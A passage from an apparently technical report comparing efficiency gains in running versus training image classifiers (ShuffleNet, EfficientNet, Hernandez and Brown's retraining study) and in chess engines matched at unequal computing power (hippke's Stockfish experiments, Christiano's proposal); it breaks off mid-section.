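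Zhang and colleagues timed ShuffleNet on a phone processor, the Qualcomm Snapdragon 820, using a single thread. At the standard resolution, AlexNet took 184 milliseconds per picture and the small ShuffleNet took 15.2, making it 12x faster. At the highest resolution they tried, the speed-up was 14x, and they summarise the results as about 13x. The operation counts, 720 million and 38 million, imply almost 19x (the paper gives 18x). The measured speed-up was smaller because the phone performed 3.9 billion multiply-adds a second when running AlexNet but only 2.5 billion when running ShuffleNet. The ShuffleNet they timed was 56.8% accurate, slightly less than AlexNet.

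Among the ShuffleNets, cutting the number of operations to a quarter usually made the network only about 2.6 times faster. Adding squeeze-and-excitation, a component that adjusts the strength of each channel, left the operation count almost unchanged but made the network 25% to 40% slower on the phone.

The gap between the reduction in operations and the measured speedup is wider for EfficientNet. EfficientNet-B1 needs about 16 times fewer operations than ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, but ran only 5.7 times faster when Tan and Le timed both on one core of an Intel server processor. Using measured speed instead of operation counts lengthens the implied doubling time by about 18% in the ShuffleNet comparison at standard resolution and by almost 60% in the EfficientNet comparison.

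*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Google, examined this disagreement more generally by comparing networks by number of parameters (the weights and other values set in training), number of operations and speed. EfficientNets were among the best for their accuracy on the first two measures, but a newer family called Swin Transformers did better on speed, measured on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor. EfficientNet's designers had searched for networks with few operations, so it is not surprising that EfficientNets look more efficient when judged by operation counts than by speed.

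The number of parameters can be even more misleading. Vision transformers divide a picture into square patches, and Dehghani and colleagues compared two versions of one network that differ only in patch size. The version with large patches has slightly more parameters, 95 million against 87 million, but needs 84 times fewer operations and runs 65 times faster. The three measures usually agree within a single family of networks, but they are more likely to disagree across the different designs that a history of efficiency has to compare.

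Measured speed also has a weakness, which is that it depends on the chip. In *Beyond MACs*, Nottebaum, Dunnhofer and Micheloni (2026) built pairs of simple test networks, one with standard convolutions and the other with depthwise ones. In the first pair, the depthwise network had 11 times fewer multiply-adds. It was about three times faster on a graphics processor handling one picture at a time and slightly faster on an iPhone 13. But it was 40% slower on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, and took nearly twice as long on an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computer for robots and other devices. These ratios are not efficiency factors, because the two networks also had different numbers of layers and were not matched for accuracy. They show that the same cut in operations can speed up one device and slow down another. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?*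 (2026) gives two common reasons why a network with a low operation count runs slowly: its operations are split into many small pieces, or the device's software supports them poorly.

### The lowest counts by 2026

The designs of 2012 to 2019 no longer hold the record for low computation. MicroNet appears to have the lowest published operation count at AlexNet's accuracy, and RAM-NAS-A0 the lowest at ResNet-50's, though a less well-known network may have beaten either.

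| Accuracy level | Network | Year | Million multiply-adds per image | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | AlexNet | 2012 | 720 | 57.2% |
| | ShuffleNet 0.5× | 2017 | 38 | 58.4% |
| | MicroNet-M2 | 2021 | 12 | 59.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 2015 | 4,100 | 76.0% |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 390 | 77.1% |
| | RAM-NAS-A0 | 2025 | 211 | 76.7% |

*MicroNet* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) took grouping further by splitting each pointwise convolution into two grouped ones. Its network needs about one sixtieth of AlexNet's computation. *RAM-NAS* (2025) describes an automated search for networks that robots can run. Its smallest network needs about one nineteenth of ResNet-50's computation, assuming the paper counts a multiply-add as one operation.

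Reductions in computation per image slowed after 2019. The computation needed to match ResNet-50's accuracy fell more than tenfold in the three and a half years before EfficientNet, then by less than half in the next six. The computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 19 in five years, then by a factor of three in the next four, and has not clearly fallen since.

Part of the slowdown may come from computation that is hard to avoid. Li and colleagues calculate that even a very thin first layer takes 2.7 million multiply-adds at the standard resolution, more than a fifth of MicroNet's total. They also trained the network for 600 epochs, compared with 90 in a common older recipe, so its low computation per image required long training for a network of its size.

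Another likely reason is that designers have changed their target from low operation counts to short running times. *RAM-NAS* reports that searching directly for short running times on a given device produced faster and more accurate networks than searching for low operation counts. *ReGLA* (2026), which presents a network with about 3 million parameters and 76.4% accuracy, includes timings on an iPhone 16 Pro. Nottebaum and colleagues designed their own networks to minimise running time and accepted higher operation counts. Running times on real devices may therefore have kept falling faster than operation counts since 2019.

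## 2020 to 2022: the gains in running image classifiers set against the gains in training them

The operation counts for AlexNet, ShuffleNet and EfficientNet show how much computation it takes to run a trained network. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown, two researchers at OpenAI, measured the computation needed for training instead. They also briefly checked the computation needed to run networks at the same accuracy levels, so the two can be compared directly.

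### Retraining old networks to an old standard

Papers usually report a network's final accuracy, not how much computation it took to reach an earlier standard. Hernandez and Brown therefore retrained 15 well-known networks from public code, with nearly the same settings for each and little tuning, and noted the epoch in which each first matched AlexNet's accuracy. Mingxing Tan, one of EfficientNet's two designers, supplied the figures for a sixteenth, EfficientNet-B0.

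AlexNet needed all 90 epochs, because the target was its own final accuracy. Counting a multiply-add as one operation, its training took

3 × 0.77 billion per image × 1.28 million images × 90 epochs = 266 × 10^15 operations.

EfficientNet-B0 uses 0.39 billion operations per image and passed the target after 4 epochs, so its training took 6 × 10^15 operations, 44 times fewer than AlexNet's. OpenAI dates AlexNet to June 2012 and EfficientNet to May 2019, seven years apart, and the published doubling time for training efficiency is 16 months. Moore's law, taken as a doubling of hardware efficiency every two years, would have given an 11x gain over the same period.

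The 44x figure compares AlexNet with the 2019 network that needed the least training computation. Many other networks needed much more. VGG-11 needed 38% more than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, and a wide version of ResNet-50 needed 16% more. Only five of the later networks set a new record for the least training computation when they appeared.

The result depends on several training choices, including the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step. The usual recipe cut the learning rate tenfold after 30 epochs, and many networks then passed the target in exactly epoch 31. Hernandez and Brown switched to a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by 2x to 4x but made no meaningful difference to final accuracy. Tan's run of EfficientNet-B0 also shortened the warm-up, an opening phase with a low learning rate, from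 five epochs to one.

The measured gain also depends on how long each model trained. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 epochs and took another 28 to gain the last 0.3 points. Hernandez and Brown note in a footnote that stopping AlexNet at epoch 62 would have made the gain 30x instead of 44x. EfficientNet-B0's training was so short that one extra epoch would have cut the gain to 35x.

Other errors understate the gain in training. Designers tune networks for final accuracy rather than fast early learning, so a newer network tuned for this target would probably have needed less training. The modern AlexNet code also seems to start from better initial weights than the original did, which makes the old network appear to need less training than it did. But the count covers only the final training run, so it overstates the gain by leaving out the automated search that produced EfficientNet-B0's design.

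### The check on running cost

Hernandez and Brown used published operation counts to make two comparisons of the computation needed to run image classifiers. ShuffleNet matched AlexNet's accuracy with 18x less computation per image after five years, so efficiency doubled every 15 months. EfficientNet-B0 matched ResNet-50 with 10x less after three and a half years, doubling every 13 months. For training a classifier to ResNet-50's level, 92.9% top-5 accuracy, they reported a 10x efficiency gain, doubling every 17 months. They concluded that the two kinds of efficiency might improve at "somewhat similar" rates, but warned that they had far fewer data points for running.

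Taken at face value, the published figures show running cost falling slightly faster, by one month per doubling at AlexNet's level and by four at ResNet-50's. The doubling-time formula gives a different picture when applied to the stated factors and periods:

| Comparison | Efficiency factor | Period | Published doubling time | Recomputed doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to AlexNet level | 44x | 7 years | 16 months | 15.4 months |
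| The same, with the shorter period | 44x | 6 years | 16 months | 13.2 months |
| The same, with AlexNet stopped at epoch 62 | 30x | 7 years | none | 17.1 months |
| Training to ResNet-50 level | 10x | 4 years | 17 months | 14.4 months |
| The same, with the corrected period | 10x | 3.5 years | none | 12.6 months |
| Running at AlexNet level | 18x | 5 years | 15 months | 14.4 months |
| Running at ResNet-50 level | 10x | 3.5 years | 13 months | 12.6 months |

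The paper's summary table gives the period for the 44x gain as six years, but the text gives seven, which matches the dates.

A larger problem with the ResNet-50 figures is that the training and running comparisons both start from the ResNet paper and end at the EfficientNet paper, yet one uses four years and the other three and a half. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public table of efficiency records that accompanied the study, dates ResNet-50 to January 2015, but the paper it links to came out in December of that year. Both comparisons should therefore use three and a half years. Since they also have the same factor, the four-month gap disappears.

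The training factor is probably not 10x. Doubling every 17 months for four years gives about 7x. Tan told Hernandez and Brown that EfficientNet-B1, the next size up from B0, reached ResNet-50's level after 71 epochs. If ResNet-50 needed the standard 90 epochs, Tan and Le's operation counts, in billions, give a training factor of (4.1 × 90) ÷ (0.70 × 71), or 7.4x. The training compute figures in OpenAI's table have a ratio of 23, but the entry for B1 appears to omit the factor of three for training, and restoring it lowers the ratio to 7.6. The 10x may be the running factor, repeated in the training row by mistake.

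Whether running or training improved faster at ResNet-50's level depends on which EfficientNet is used in the comparison. Training efficiency, measured with B1, improved 7.4x in three and a half years, a doubling time of 14.5 months. The doubling time for running is two months shorter than that when measured with B0. With B1, however, running efficiency improved only 5.9x, and its doubling time is 16.5 months, two months longer than for training.

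At AlexNet's level of accuracy, the remaining gap between the doubling times for training and running is one month. A training gain of 57x instead of 44x would close it, and changing the learning-rate schedule alone moved the measurements by more than that. The two comparisons also end at different dates, since the one for running stops at ShuffleNet in July 2017. By that month, training efficiency had risen 21x and running efficiency 18x. Over the same 61 months, those gains give doubling times of 13.9 months for training and 14.6 for running, the reverse of the published order.

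Each figure for the gains in running comes from one pair of networks, so we can't estimate how much such figures vary. The choice of dates, networks and training recipe can easily produce a gap of one to four months.

### The factor that the two gains share

Training and running costs are also linked by arithmetic, because each training image takes about as much computation as three forward passes. Epoch AI found that deep convolutional networks trained on many images at a time almost always come close to this ratio, though other settings range from two to four forward passes. When an old and a new network train on the same images and have the same ratio, the ratio and the number of images cancel, which leaves

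training factor = (old operations per image ÷ new operations per image) × (old epochs ÷ new epochs).

The first term is the running factor for that pair of networks, so training can gain more than running only if the new network also learns in fewer epochs. Hernandez and Brown split their results in this way for each network that set a training record, always relative to AlexNet:

| Network | Year | Factor from cheaper passes | Factor from fewer epochs | Training factor |
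|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 0.38x | 11x | 4.3x |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 1.35x | 8.2x | 11x |
| ShuffleNet 1× | 2017 | 5.5x | 3.8x | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 1× | 2018 | 5.5x | 4.5x | 25x |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 2.0x | 22x | 44x |

The share of the training gain that came from using less compute per pass varies widely between models. ShuffleNet's 21x gain is 4.4 doublings, of which 2.5 came from less compute per pass and 1.9 from fewer epochs. EfficientNet-B0's 44x gain is 5.5 doublings, only one of which came from less compute per pass. GoogLeNet takes more than twice as much compute as AlexNet to run, but it needed less than a quarter as much to train.

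Fewer epochs contribute less to the training gain at ResNet-50's accuracy than at AlexNet's. EfficientNet-B1's 7.4x gain combines a 5.9x reduction in compute per pass with a reduction of less than 1.3x in epochs. This is probably because B1's final accuracy is much closer to its target. Fully trained, EfficientNet-B0 reaches 93.3% top-5 accuracy, so it passes AlexNet's 79.1% almost at once. B1 ends at 94.4%, not far above ResNet-50's 92.9%, so it needs most of a normal training run to get there. An easy target therefore saves many training epochs but doesn't reduce the compute needed to run the network.

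Some inventions mainly helped networks learn faster. Batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training, cut the training needed to match an early GoogLeNet-type network by 14x in its inventors' tests. Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, made deep networks easier to train. Hernandez and Brown credit both with part of the gain, along with sparser connections between channels, better sizing and automated search, but did not test each separately. If sparser connections account for 4.3x of ShuffleNet v2's 25x gain, as Hernandez and Brown suggest, only 5.8x is left for batch normalization and residual connections together, well below the 14x claimed for batch normalization alone.

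Gains measured one at a time evidently do not multiply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports the same for language models, where several improvements together could save less than the product of their separate savings. It also reports that the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm is the reference. The choice between 62 and 90 epochs for AlexNet is a small example of that problem.

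The 44x gain in training and the 18x gain in running overlap, because both include the reduction in compute per forward pass. They are therefore not independent evidence about the pace of software progress, and multiplying them would count that reduction twice.

### Cheap to run or cheap to train

The 18x running gain and the 21x training gain come from different sizes of Zhang and colleagues' ShuffleNet. Hernandez and Brown trained the 1× version for their training record but took the running figure from the 0.5× version, which has half as many channels. The 1× version needs 140 million operations per image, about a fifth of AlexNet's count, which is too many for an 18x running gain.

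The smaller 0.5× version may well have needed more training computation than the 1× version. Zhang and colleagues trained their networks for 300,000 steps of 1,024 images each, or about 240 epochs of ImageNet. Over that run, the 0.5× version uses roughly 1/7 of AlexNet's training computation, while the 1× version had matched AlexNet's accuracy with 1/21 of it after only 24 epochs. The 0.5× version could have stopped somewhat earlier, since its best variant finished slightly above AlexNet's accuracy, but it would have had to reach that accuracy within 88 epochs to use as little computation as the 1× version.

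A small network tends to need more epochs because accuracy rises quickly at first and then slowly. A large network passes a modest target during the fast phase, and training can stop there. A small network whose final accuracy barely exceeds the target reaches it only in the slow phase, where AlexNet took 28 epochs to gain 0.3 points. Shrinking the network further would eventually make the target unreachable.

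For training, a model of intermediate size is best. Hernandez and Brown tried larger and smaller versions and judged that ShuffleNet v2 1× and EfficientNet-B0 were close to the right size for reaching AlexNet's accuracy. ResNet-50 was too big, and reducing its depth, width and resolution cut the training computation by a factor of 2.1.

At AlexNet's accuracy, EfficientNet-B0 reduces training computation by a factor of 44 and running computation by a factor of 2, while ShuffleNet 0.5× reduces running computation by a factor of 19 and training computation by a factor of perhaps 7. No network measured here achieves the largest reduction in both. The better choice depends on how many pictures the network will classify. Training EfficientNet-B0 takes about 29 × 10^15 fewer operations than a full training run of ShuffleNet 0.5×, but it uses 0.35 billion more operations per picture, so ShuffleNet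 0.5× requires less total computation after about 80 million pictures.

Because of this trade-off, running efficiency and training efficiency are two separate frontiers rather than two properties of one improving program. In vision, both doubled roughly every 13 to 17 months at a fixed accuracy between 2012 and 2019, and the evidence does not show that either improved faster. Using measured running times instead of operation counts would shift the comparison slightly towards training, because the 13x speed-up that Zhang and colleagues report on a phone gives a doubling time of about 16 months. But the training figures also count operations, and nobody timed the old and new training runs on the same chip for this comparison.

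### Erdil and Besiroglu's statistical estimate

Using a different method, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated a much faster rate for training in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They found that better algorithms halved the computation needed to train an image classifier every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They objected that measuring progress at a single accuracy level is arbitrary. Algorithms seem to matter little if the target is easy, because an old network can reach it with a little more computation, but they seem to explain almost everything if the target is so hard that an old network might need an enormous amount.

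They therefore fitted one equation to many published results instead of following the cheapest network at one level. They extended an existing dataset of 124 vision models tested on ImageNet, took at most three models from any paper, and recorded each one's accuracy, year, training computation and number of training images. In simplified form, the equation is

top-1 accuracy = S(C) × S(D), where S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

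S turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. C stands for effective computation and D for effective data, and because the equation multiplies the two terms, a shortage of either holds accuracy down. Effective computation is

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(training computation),

with training computation measured as a multiple of AlexNet's. D has the same form, with the number of training images in place of computation.

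The year term captures progress in algorithms. Publishing a network one year later adds 0.159 to C, and an older network would need 2.8 times as much training computation to gain the same amount. That implies a doubling time of 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the equation to many random resamples of the data, which gave an average of 8.95 months and the wide interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. Over seven years, a doubling time of 8.95 months would compound to a gain of about 670x, while 25.4 months would give 10x and 3.55 months about 13 million x. The 44x from retraining lies inside that range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any plausible figure.

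Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their central estimate is faster than 16 months. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is a low target. Their own calculations lend this only limited support:

| Top-1 accuracy held fixed | Halving time of training computation |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The halving time varies tenfold across the table, but nearly all of the variation comes from the last row, whose target accuracy is above the roughly 87% that the best networks had reached without extra training data. Between 60% and 80% accuracy, the halving time changes by only one month. Near AlexNet's accuracy, the equation still gives a halving time less than half the 16 months found by retraining, so the choice of target accuracy cannot be the main cause of the difference.

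The second reason is that retrained copies of old networks benefit from modern software libraries, which run the same arithmetic faster. This doesn't change Hernandez and Brown's counts, because they counted operations rather than measuring time. Erdil and Besiroglu also worked mostly from operation counts, but for some models they had to infer computation from training time and an assumed rate of chip use. For those models, a better library could be mistaken for a better algorithm.

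Differences in method probably explain more. Retraining tracks the record-holders, while the equation describes the trend across published models, most of whose developers were trying to raise accuracy, not save computation. Erdil and Besiroglu also left out all models found by automated search, which excludes EfficientNet, the end point of the 44x gain. They used their equation to estimate what an old type of network would have achieved with far more computation than anyone gave it, whereas retraining directly tests whether a network reaches 79.1%. They also assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too few early models to test for changes, and they say their results do not show that the rate was constant.

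Their estimate also cannot separate the two parts of the training factor, because forward passes that need less computation and training for fewer epochs both fall under the same year term. The equation does separate savings in computation from better use of a limited set of images, and savings in computation make up most of the estimated algorithmic progress. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, for example, algorithms account for an estimated 65% of the gain in accuracy, with 60 points from savings in computation and 5 from better use of data. Larger training runs account for the other 35%.

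Erdil and Besiroglu did not make a matching estimate for the compute needed to run classifiers. Comparing their 9 months for training with the 15 months for running would suggest that training efficiency improved much faster, but the gap would reflect the different methods at least as much as any difference between training and running. A fair comparison would require fitting the same kind of equation to operations per image.

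### Training costs since 2019

No one appears to have extended the retraining series. OpenAI invited other researchers to submit new records to its table, but the last entry is EfficientNet, and OpenAI last changed the page on 1 June 2020. An earlier edition of MLPerf Training, an industry contest in training speed, included ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a target of 75.9% accuracy, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*. Image classification is no longer among the tasks listed for the 2025 round in IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*. So researchers still cite the old numbers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* repeats the 44x figure, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the 2022 estimate.

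The price of training kept falling for a while. A public contest run by Stanford DAWN recorded the cost of renting machines to train any network to 93% top-5 accuracy, about ResNet-50's level. The organisers' first entry, in October 2017, cost $2,323. By March 2020, a team at Alibaba had cut the cost to $7.43, a fall of more than 300-fold. The first entry used ResNet-152 and Alibaba's used a slightly revised version of the smaller ResNet-50, but that change explains only a small part of the fall. Most of it came from better software, better chips and lower rental prices. Since most of the cheap entries trained some form of ResNet-50, the contest did little to reduce the number of operations needed to classify a picture.

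A cleaner recent test comes from AlgoPerf, a competition in which entrants may change only the training algorithm. The networks, data and hardware stay the same, so faster training does not change the compute needed to run the finished network. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, from 18 entries by 10 teams. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the overall winner, a method called Distributed Shampoo, reached the target in 43% of the allowed time, compared with 91% for the organisers' tuned baseline, a speed-up of 2.1x. Across all eight tasks, which included speech and translation, the winner was about 28% faster than the baseline on average.

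ResNet-50 was much harder to speed up. Only one entry reached its target reliably, and that entry took 97% of the allowed time. Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest that the settings they used to determine the target may have suited this network unusually well, because researchers had studied it for so long.

Another training algorithm, in *NysAct* (2025), brought a small vision transformer to 68% top-1 accuracy in 119 epochs, compared with 144 for the standard method, a 1.2x reduction. On ResNet-50, its final accuracy was slightly below the standard method's. Gains of 1.2x to 2.1x are small compared with EfficientNet-B0's 22x reduction in epochs, but they come from the training algorithm alone. A new record for training to AlexNet's or ResNet-50's level could also use newer network designs and training recipes that neither test allowed to vary.

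## 2020 to 2022: old and new chess engines matched at unequal computing power

A tester can equalize the strength of an old and a new engine by slowing the new engine down or by giving the old engine more time. Enthusiasts tried both between 2020 and 2022 and got very different efficiency factors, because the reduction in computing power depends on how well the engines have to play.

### A modern engine on a slow machine

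In August 2020 hippke, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, published *Measuring hardware overhang*. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but nobody has yet written software that uses them well. Once somebody does, the software can run immediately on existing machines. To measure the overhang in chess, hippke asked how old a home computer running a modern engine could be and still match Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom Deep Blue beat in 1997.

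The experiment imitated slow processors on a modern machine by limiting the nodes searched per move. Stockfish 8, one of the strongest engines with a hand-written evaluation, played about 10,000 games against slowed copies of itself and against older engines, which tied the results to a known rating scale. Using old speed tests, hippke then matched each node count to a processor speed and each speed to a year. By hippke's estimate, the dates could be off by up to two years and the computation by perhaps 20%.

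Stockfish 8's rating fell to 2850, the figure hippke used for Kasparov, at 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz 486-DX4, a home processor introduced in 1994, executes about 70 million per second. An ordinary desktop computer running modern software could therefore have matched the world champion in 1994, three years before IBM's supercomputer did.

The post puts the overhang at slightly more than 10 years, or two to three orders of magnitude in computation (100x to 1,000x). Only the lower figure fits 10 years of hardware progress. If speed doubles every 18 months, it rises about 100x in 10 years, while a 1,000x rise would require doubling every year. The higher figure seems to describe how much hippke slowed Stockfish down, not a comparison with an older engine. When a reader asked about engines from around 2000, hippke agreed that Stockfish 8 could match them with about 1.5 orders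 of magnitude (roughly 30x) less computation.

### The 2021 rerun

In July 2021 hippke repeated the experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, with enough detail to reproduce it. CCRL, a volunteer group that rates chess engines, had rated Stockfish 8 at 3302 on a 2.4 GHz Athlon with 15 minutes for 40 moves. That allows 22.5 seconds a move, enough for about 17.5 million nodes. A machine ten times faster searches the same number of nodes in 2.24 seconds. hippke matched the engine against a copy with half the thinking time, then kept halving the time and subtracted the rating lost at each step from 3302.

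| Nodes per move | Rating | Points lost by the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 8.7 million | 3288 | 14 |
| 4.4 million | 3268 | 20 |
| 2.2 million | 3240 | 28 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
| 546,000 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34,000 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

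Stockfish 8 loses 500 points with 256 times less computation. Halving the computation lowers its rating by 14 points at the top of the table and by 335 at the bottom. The first 16-fold cut lowers it by 97 points and the last by 899.

The individual steps are noisy. hippke played 100 games for the early ones and 1,000 in the second half. A match of 100 games with many draws has a margin of error of about 40 points, more than any of the first four losses. Ed Schröder, who wrote the engine Rebel, reports a slower decline in *Experiments*. When he doubled Stockfish 9's time against itself, it gained 109 points in games of 40 moves in 15 seconds and about 45 in games of 40 moves in 20 minutes. His slow games allowed more time per move than hippke's top row, so 14 points is probably too low. The gain from doubling also varies by engine. In data that hippke added from another test, Houdini 3 gained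 more than 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million nodes a move, while Stockfish 8's gain had fallen below 70 by about 1 million.

For the rerun, hippke dated the hardware by how fast Stockfish ran on old processors instead of by the processors' general instruction speed. This moved the date at which Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. Engines of the time reached that level on home computers in about 2006, so Stockfish 8's lead was about 10 years. hippke described the earlier graph as showing a lead closer to 15 years, although the 2020 text had said slightly more than 10.

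The new date is also uncertain. Interpolating in the table puts Kasparov's 2850 at about 83,000 nodes per move, which requires only 3,700 nodes per second at 22.5 seconds a move. hippke lists a 386 processor from 1989 at 1,000 nodes per second and a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 at 6,200, which suggests a date of about 1993. Treating nodes per move as nodes per second is one way to get 1997, but hippke does not explain in the post how the graph was drawn. The 2850 target is also a problem because CCRL's ratings come from games between engines, while Kasparov's came from games between people.

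### Better software, bigger computers and adapted software

The rerun was partly a response to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who wanted to know how easy it is to improve software. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* he offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate three sources of progress:

- better software
- bigger computers
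- software that is better adapted to bigger computers.

The third had caused much of the trouble in the TalkChess argument of 2008.

Christiano proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one. In the old-level match, the old engine runs on a computer from its own time, and the tester finds how little computation the new engine needs to beat it. In the modern-level match, the new engine runs on a modern computer, and the tester finds how much computation the old engine needs to compete. He used made-up results to show how much the two answers could differ. The new engine might need only 1% of the old computer's power, a factor of 100, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the modern computer's power.

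The old-level match probably understates progress because programmers stopped improving engines for slow machines. Stockfish's developers keep the changes that help on modern computers, where an engine examines millions of nodes a move. Few people in the last twenty years have tried to get the best chess out of 50,000 nodes. Some newer designs even do worse with so little computation. In the 2020 experiment, Leela Chess Zero, which uses a large neural network, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a simulated 200 MHz Pentium.

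The modern-level match has the opposite bias. An old engine's developers chose methods that worked well on the computers they had, and the engine still uses those methods when a tester gives it thousands of times more computation. The developers might have known how to adapt it but had no reason to. Suppose the old engine needs 10,000 times as much computation as the new one to play equally well, and a year of retuning with ideas already known at the time would have reduced that to 500 times. The 10,000x gap is then the product of 20x from the lack of adaptation and 500x from better software, but a match between the two engines measures only the total.

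Christiano expected the usual measures of software progress to fall between the two results. He cared most about the effect of better software alone when forecasting what a large investment in software research would achieve. The old-level match comes closer to measuring that effect.

Christiano also wanted to limit modern engines' use of past computation, such as stored opening moves and tables of solved endgames produced by large computers. hippke played without either, and estimated that the largest endgame tables add about 50 points. Christiano also worried that the 2020 experiment had not reduced memory to the size of an old machine's. Tests in *Useful data*, a collection of results from the Stockfish project, suggest that memory matters little. In games with four minutes a side, cutting the memory for stored positions from 256 megabytes to 16 weakened Stockfish 15.1 by about 21 points,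 and cutting it to one megabyte weakened it by 95. A slow machine also examines fewer positions, so it has fewer to store.

### Twenty years of software at the old level

hippke then made graphs for Christiano that compared Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship. Christiano concluded from them that modern software would have let a team win that title with about 50 times less computation than the winner used. He treated this as 20 years of progress, which gives

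doubling time = 20 years × ln 2 ÷ ln 50 = 20 × 0.693 ÷ 3.912, or about 3.5 years.

This is much slower than the 13 to 17 months for image classifiers. It is also slower than the roughly two years that the Swedish rating list implies for 1995 to 2007, when the testers rated each program on hardware close to what it was designed for.

Christiano read the 50x off a graph, but the doubling time would not change much if he misread it. It would be 4.1 years at 30x and 3 years at 100x. A larger uncertainty is how much faster Stockfish 8 could have run on a 1995 computer if somebody had rewritten it for that hardware. hippke guessed that running it unchanged wastes "a factor of a few". If rewriting it made it three times faster, the factor would be 150x and the doubling time 2.8 years.

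Christiano chose Stockfish 8, which dates from 2016, because later versions evaluate positions with NNUE, a small neural network. Training such a network takes a lot of computation, and he did not want to count the benefit of that computation as software progress.

Modern hardware would have helped the 1995 team much more than modern software. Christiano put the saving from hardware at well over 1,000x, or a doubling at least every two years. He concluded that hardware had contributed several times as much as software at this level of play, even though investment in chess software had grown much faster.

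The choice of Fritz matters too, because it ran on an ordinary computer. Christiano noted that the ratio for Deep Blue would be far more extreme. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, a normal time for a tournament move. That is over 400,000 times the 83,000 nodes at which Stockfish 8 reaches 2850. Deep Blue's chips used very little computation per position, so this ratio doesn't measure the efficiency gain in operations, but it shows how easily a compute-heavy baseline can inflate the apparent gain.

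### Old engines on modern hardware

For the modern-level match, hippke needed an old engine that current testing programs could run. The Fritz of the 1990s used its own protocol to communicate with other programs, and hippke found no converter. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) therefore used Rebel 6, which Schröder had converted to the modern standard. Rebel 6 came from a family of engines that had won the world computer championship in 1992.

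Rebel 6 played 1,000 games overnight against a current Stockfish and lost them all, despite running on a faster computer than the 90 MHz Pentium on which it was rated 2415. Stockfish 13 was rated 3544. The result shows that Rebel was much weaker, but it gives no efficiency factor because the engines were not evenly matched. Giving Rebel more time soon becomes impractical. If it needed 10,000 times as much, a one-minute allowance would become about a week. Slowing Stockfish down instead would again compare the engines at the old level of play.

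hippke settled for a smaller gap between Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computation to draw level, so software efficiency doubled every 19 months. Over the same eight years, the speed of a good processor costing less than $1,000 rose about 8x, from 10 million to 78 million nodes per second. Software therefore provided five doublings and hardware three.

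hippke gives a range of 30x to 35x, which looks too narrow. Each setting had about 100 games, and an error of 40 points in the score would move the break-even point to somewhere between roughly 20x and 50x. That would still give a doubling time of 17 to 22 months. The games were also very fast, at 30 seconds or less each. hippke assumed that longer games would give the same result but did not test this. The example command in the post runs Stockfish 14, not 13, so it is not entirely certain which version played.

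Stockfish 13 also uses NNUE. The 32x figure therefore includes the effect of switching to a neural network but not the computation used to train it. Christiano had avoided this in the comparison with Fritz.

Stockfish 3 gained 189 points with eight times the computation. hippke compared this gain with the gap between the two versions, which is 379 points on CCRL's list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. Those tests match versions of the same engine against each other and show larger differences. hippke concluded that computing power explains 30% to 50% of progress in computer chess and algorithms explain the rest.

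That calculation overstates hardware's share. Both gaps compare the two versions on equal hardware, so they reflect only software progress. Adding the 189 points gained from faster hardware to each gap gives totals of 568 and 820, of which hardware supplied 33% and 23%. Counted in doublings instead of points, hardware's share is three out of eight, or 38%.

### How the ratio changes with the level of play

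The Stockfish project has since tested directly whether the ratio stays the same in longer games. *Useful data* reports matches between Stockfish 14, from 2021, and Stockfish 17, from 2024, with more than 70,000 games at each setting. When Stockfish 17 had 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move, Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as much time to match it. When Stockfish 17 had a minute plus 0.6 seconds per move, Stockfish 14 needed about 16 times as much. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the largest handicap the project tried was 8x, and Stockfish 17 still won with it. In announcing version 17, the project used the lower figure, promising analysis "at least 6 times faster" than with version 14.

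The ratio rises because each doubling of time added fewer rating points in the slower games, so the older engine needed more doublings to catch up. In the raw results, with equal time and the same set of openings, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by about 165 points in both the fast and the slower games. Giving Stockfish 14 four times as long recovered 124 of those points in the fast games but only 76 in the slower ones.

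Matches between engines from different periods give widely varying rates:

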